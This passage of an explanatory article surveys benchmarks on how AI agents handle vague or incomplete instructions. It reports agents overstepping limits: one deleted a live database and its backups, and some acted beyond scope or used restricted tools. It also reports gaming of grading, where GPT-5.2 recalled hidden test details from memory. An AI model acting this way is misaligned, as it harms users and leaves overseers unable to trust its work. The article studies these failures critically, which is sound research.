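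Asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. Opus 4.6's questions resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. But if an agent asks late, it may already have built on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies this trade-off and notes that earlier benchmarks of long tasks do not vary the timing of clarification.

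Tests can also make it easier for agents to ask for clarification than it is in ordinary use. *LHAW* warned its agents in their instructions that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to use a tool for asking the user questions. Few people would add that warning to their own request, since they seldom know what they have left out.

### Which gaps matter most

*AM-Bench* tested newer models, including two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses. It has 48 tasks, each with a complete description and six incomplete ones. The incomplete descriptions omit or only vaguely state the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. In 76.5% of runs with complete descriptions, the agents finished the task without breaking a constraint.

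Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how the agents would have performed with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete description.

| What was unclear | Success, ambiguous | Success, missing | Estimate with answers, ambiguous | Estimate with answers, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
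| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 31.6% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 3.2% |

Answers to the agents' questions would help most when the goal is missing, since an agent with no goal often has to stop and ask. They would help little when constraints are missing, because the agents seldom asked about them. The estimate assumes that every answer restores the whole description, so real answers would probably help less.

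Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success with complete descriptions but the lowest average success with incomplete ones. An agent's success with clear instructions is therefore a poor guide to how it handles unclear ones. The harness also made a large difference to how often agents asked questions. They did so in 26.6% of runs with incomplete descriptions in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

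### Lucky guesses on websites and phones

Agents that operate apps and websites through the screen face the same gaps in their instructions. On phone tasks in *AmbiBench* (2026), the agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Some agents that completed no ambiguous tasks still scored well on measures of partial success, because they had guessed some of the requirements from general knowledge. Fairy, which was weaker at carrying out clear instructions but could question the user, reached 26.2% on incomplete instructions.

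*EgoUseBench* (2026) shows that an apparent success can often be a guess. It reviewed successful runs on 28 tasks that called for clarification, checking what information each agent had before it selected an item on a website. In 55 of the 64 successes reviewed for three of the models, Terra, Gemini and Doubao, at least two readings of the request still pointed to different items when the agent chose. The agent had received an answer that settled which item was meant in only three of the 64.

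Terra chose correctly in 23 of its 28 runs, more than the half expected from choosing at random between two equally likely items. The intended item was probably often the more obvious one, which makes guessing a reasonable strategy on these tasks. But the success rate doesn't show what Terra would do for a user who wanted the less obvious item.

### Hidden tests and the reward for guessing

Developers can train coding agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the program passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it fails. If a task description has a gap and the agent's best guess matches the tests with probability p, an agent that guesses gets an average reward of p. If nobody in the training environment answers questions, an agent that stops to ask gets 0, so guessing yields a higher average reward even when p is 0.05.

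If a simulated user answers questions, asking can increase the agent's reward, as under the ask-or-guess rule, but this kind of reward is still the same for all wrong guesses. An agent that deletes the wrong file gets 0, the same as one that leaves the task unfinished, so training doesn't encourage it to be more careful where mistakes do more harm.

Trinh and colleagues tested a different reward. They scored a model's questions by precision (the share that targeted a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps resolved), combined as

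Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%, so asking about everything earns a low score. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its success, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks, so agents can learn when to ask. The result is consistent with the idea that rewards for passing tests discourage questions, but it does not prove that such rewards made current models reluctant to ask.

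Hidden tests can also reward an agent for guessing what they check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because the audit covered problems that models often failed.

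In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. In one problem, a diagram tool must be changed to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution fails if it uses another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three faults.

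The request for type hints is merely coarse for a user, who would accept any function name. It is underspecified for an agent graded by the tests, which require a specific name that the agent can supply only by luck or from memory. OpenAI also found evidence that GPT-5.2 was drawing on memory when it solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

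The audit concerns a benchmark, so it doesn't show that any company trained a model on faulty tests. But training on similar tests would reward an agent for predicting what the grader checks for, even where a user would accept something else. Epoch AI's independent page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed".

These faults also affect Ambig-SWE, which uses the same 500 problems. A model that remembers the original fix can succeed with a shortened report, which makes the missing details look less important than they are. Faulty tests can reject a correct solution even when the agent has the full report.

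### What silence permits

The scope of an instruction is the objects and actions it permits, and people leave most of it unstated. A developer who asks an agent to delete old branches (separate lines of work on the code) expects it to leave a colleague's unfinished branch alone, but may not think to say so.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported case from 2026 in which an agent was working on a company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The instruction did not confine it to that environment, and the agent deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting car-rental businesses that relied on the system. A clearer instruction might have helped, but an account without access to the live system would have been a stronger safeguard.

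Ji and colleagues studied such errors under controlled conditions, using 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting branches, restarting services and silencing alerts. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The environment and the correct action stay the same across versions. The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, with permission prompts turned off.

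| Result | Target named exactly | Target described most vaguely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those runs: correct action and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Of those runs: changed a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Of those runs: exceeded the scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The last two rows overlap because one action can count in both. The agents acted only slightly less often when the target was vague, and they usually picked a plausible object from the files around them. Even with an exact target, nearly a third of the actions went too far, so naming the object does not by itself limit what an agent does.

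The damage a mistake could do had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. Under the ask-or-guess rule, they should ask far more often in the second case. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, perhaps because "which branch do you mean?" is an easy question to form. A dangerous setting doesn't suggest a specific question, because no particular fact is missing.

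As in *AM-Bench*, the harness affected how often agents asked. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness and in 10.5% in the OpenCode harness, where it more often stopped after only describing what it would do. The study used fairly small or inexpensive models and partly simulated tools, so its percentages don't predict how often accidents happen in practice.

In *AM-Bench*, agents respected the constraints in 98.7% of runs when the task description stated them in full, but in only 4.7% when it omitted them. In the latter case they weren't disobeying, because nobody had told them the rules. A careful employee might follow some of these rules, such as leaving credentials alone, without being told, but the agents mostly used whatever tools they had, including restricted ones.

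Ji and colleagues recommend that harnesses require confirmation for irreversible or far-reaching commands, and that the operating system block the most dangerous ones even if the model proposes them. Too many confirmations could lead users to approve commands without checking them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Users surely consider some of those approvals carefully, but a person who approves prompts out of habit may also approve the deletion of a live database.
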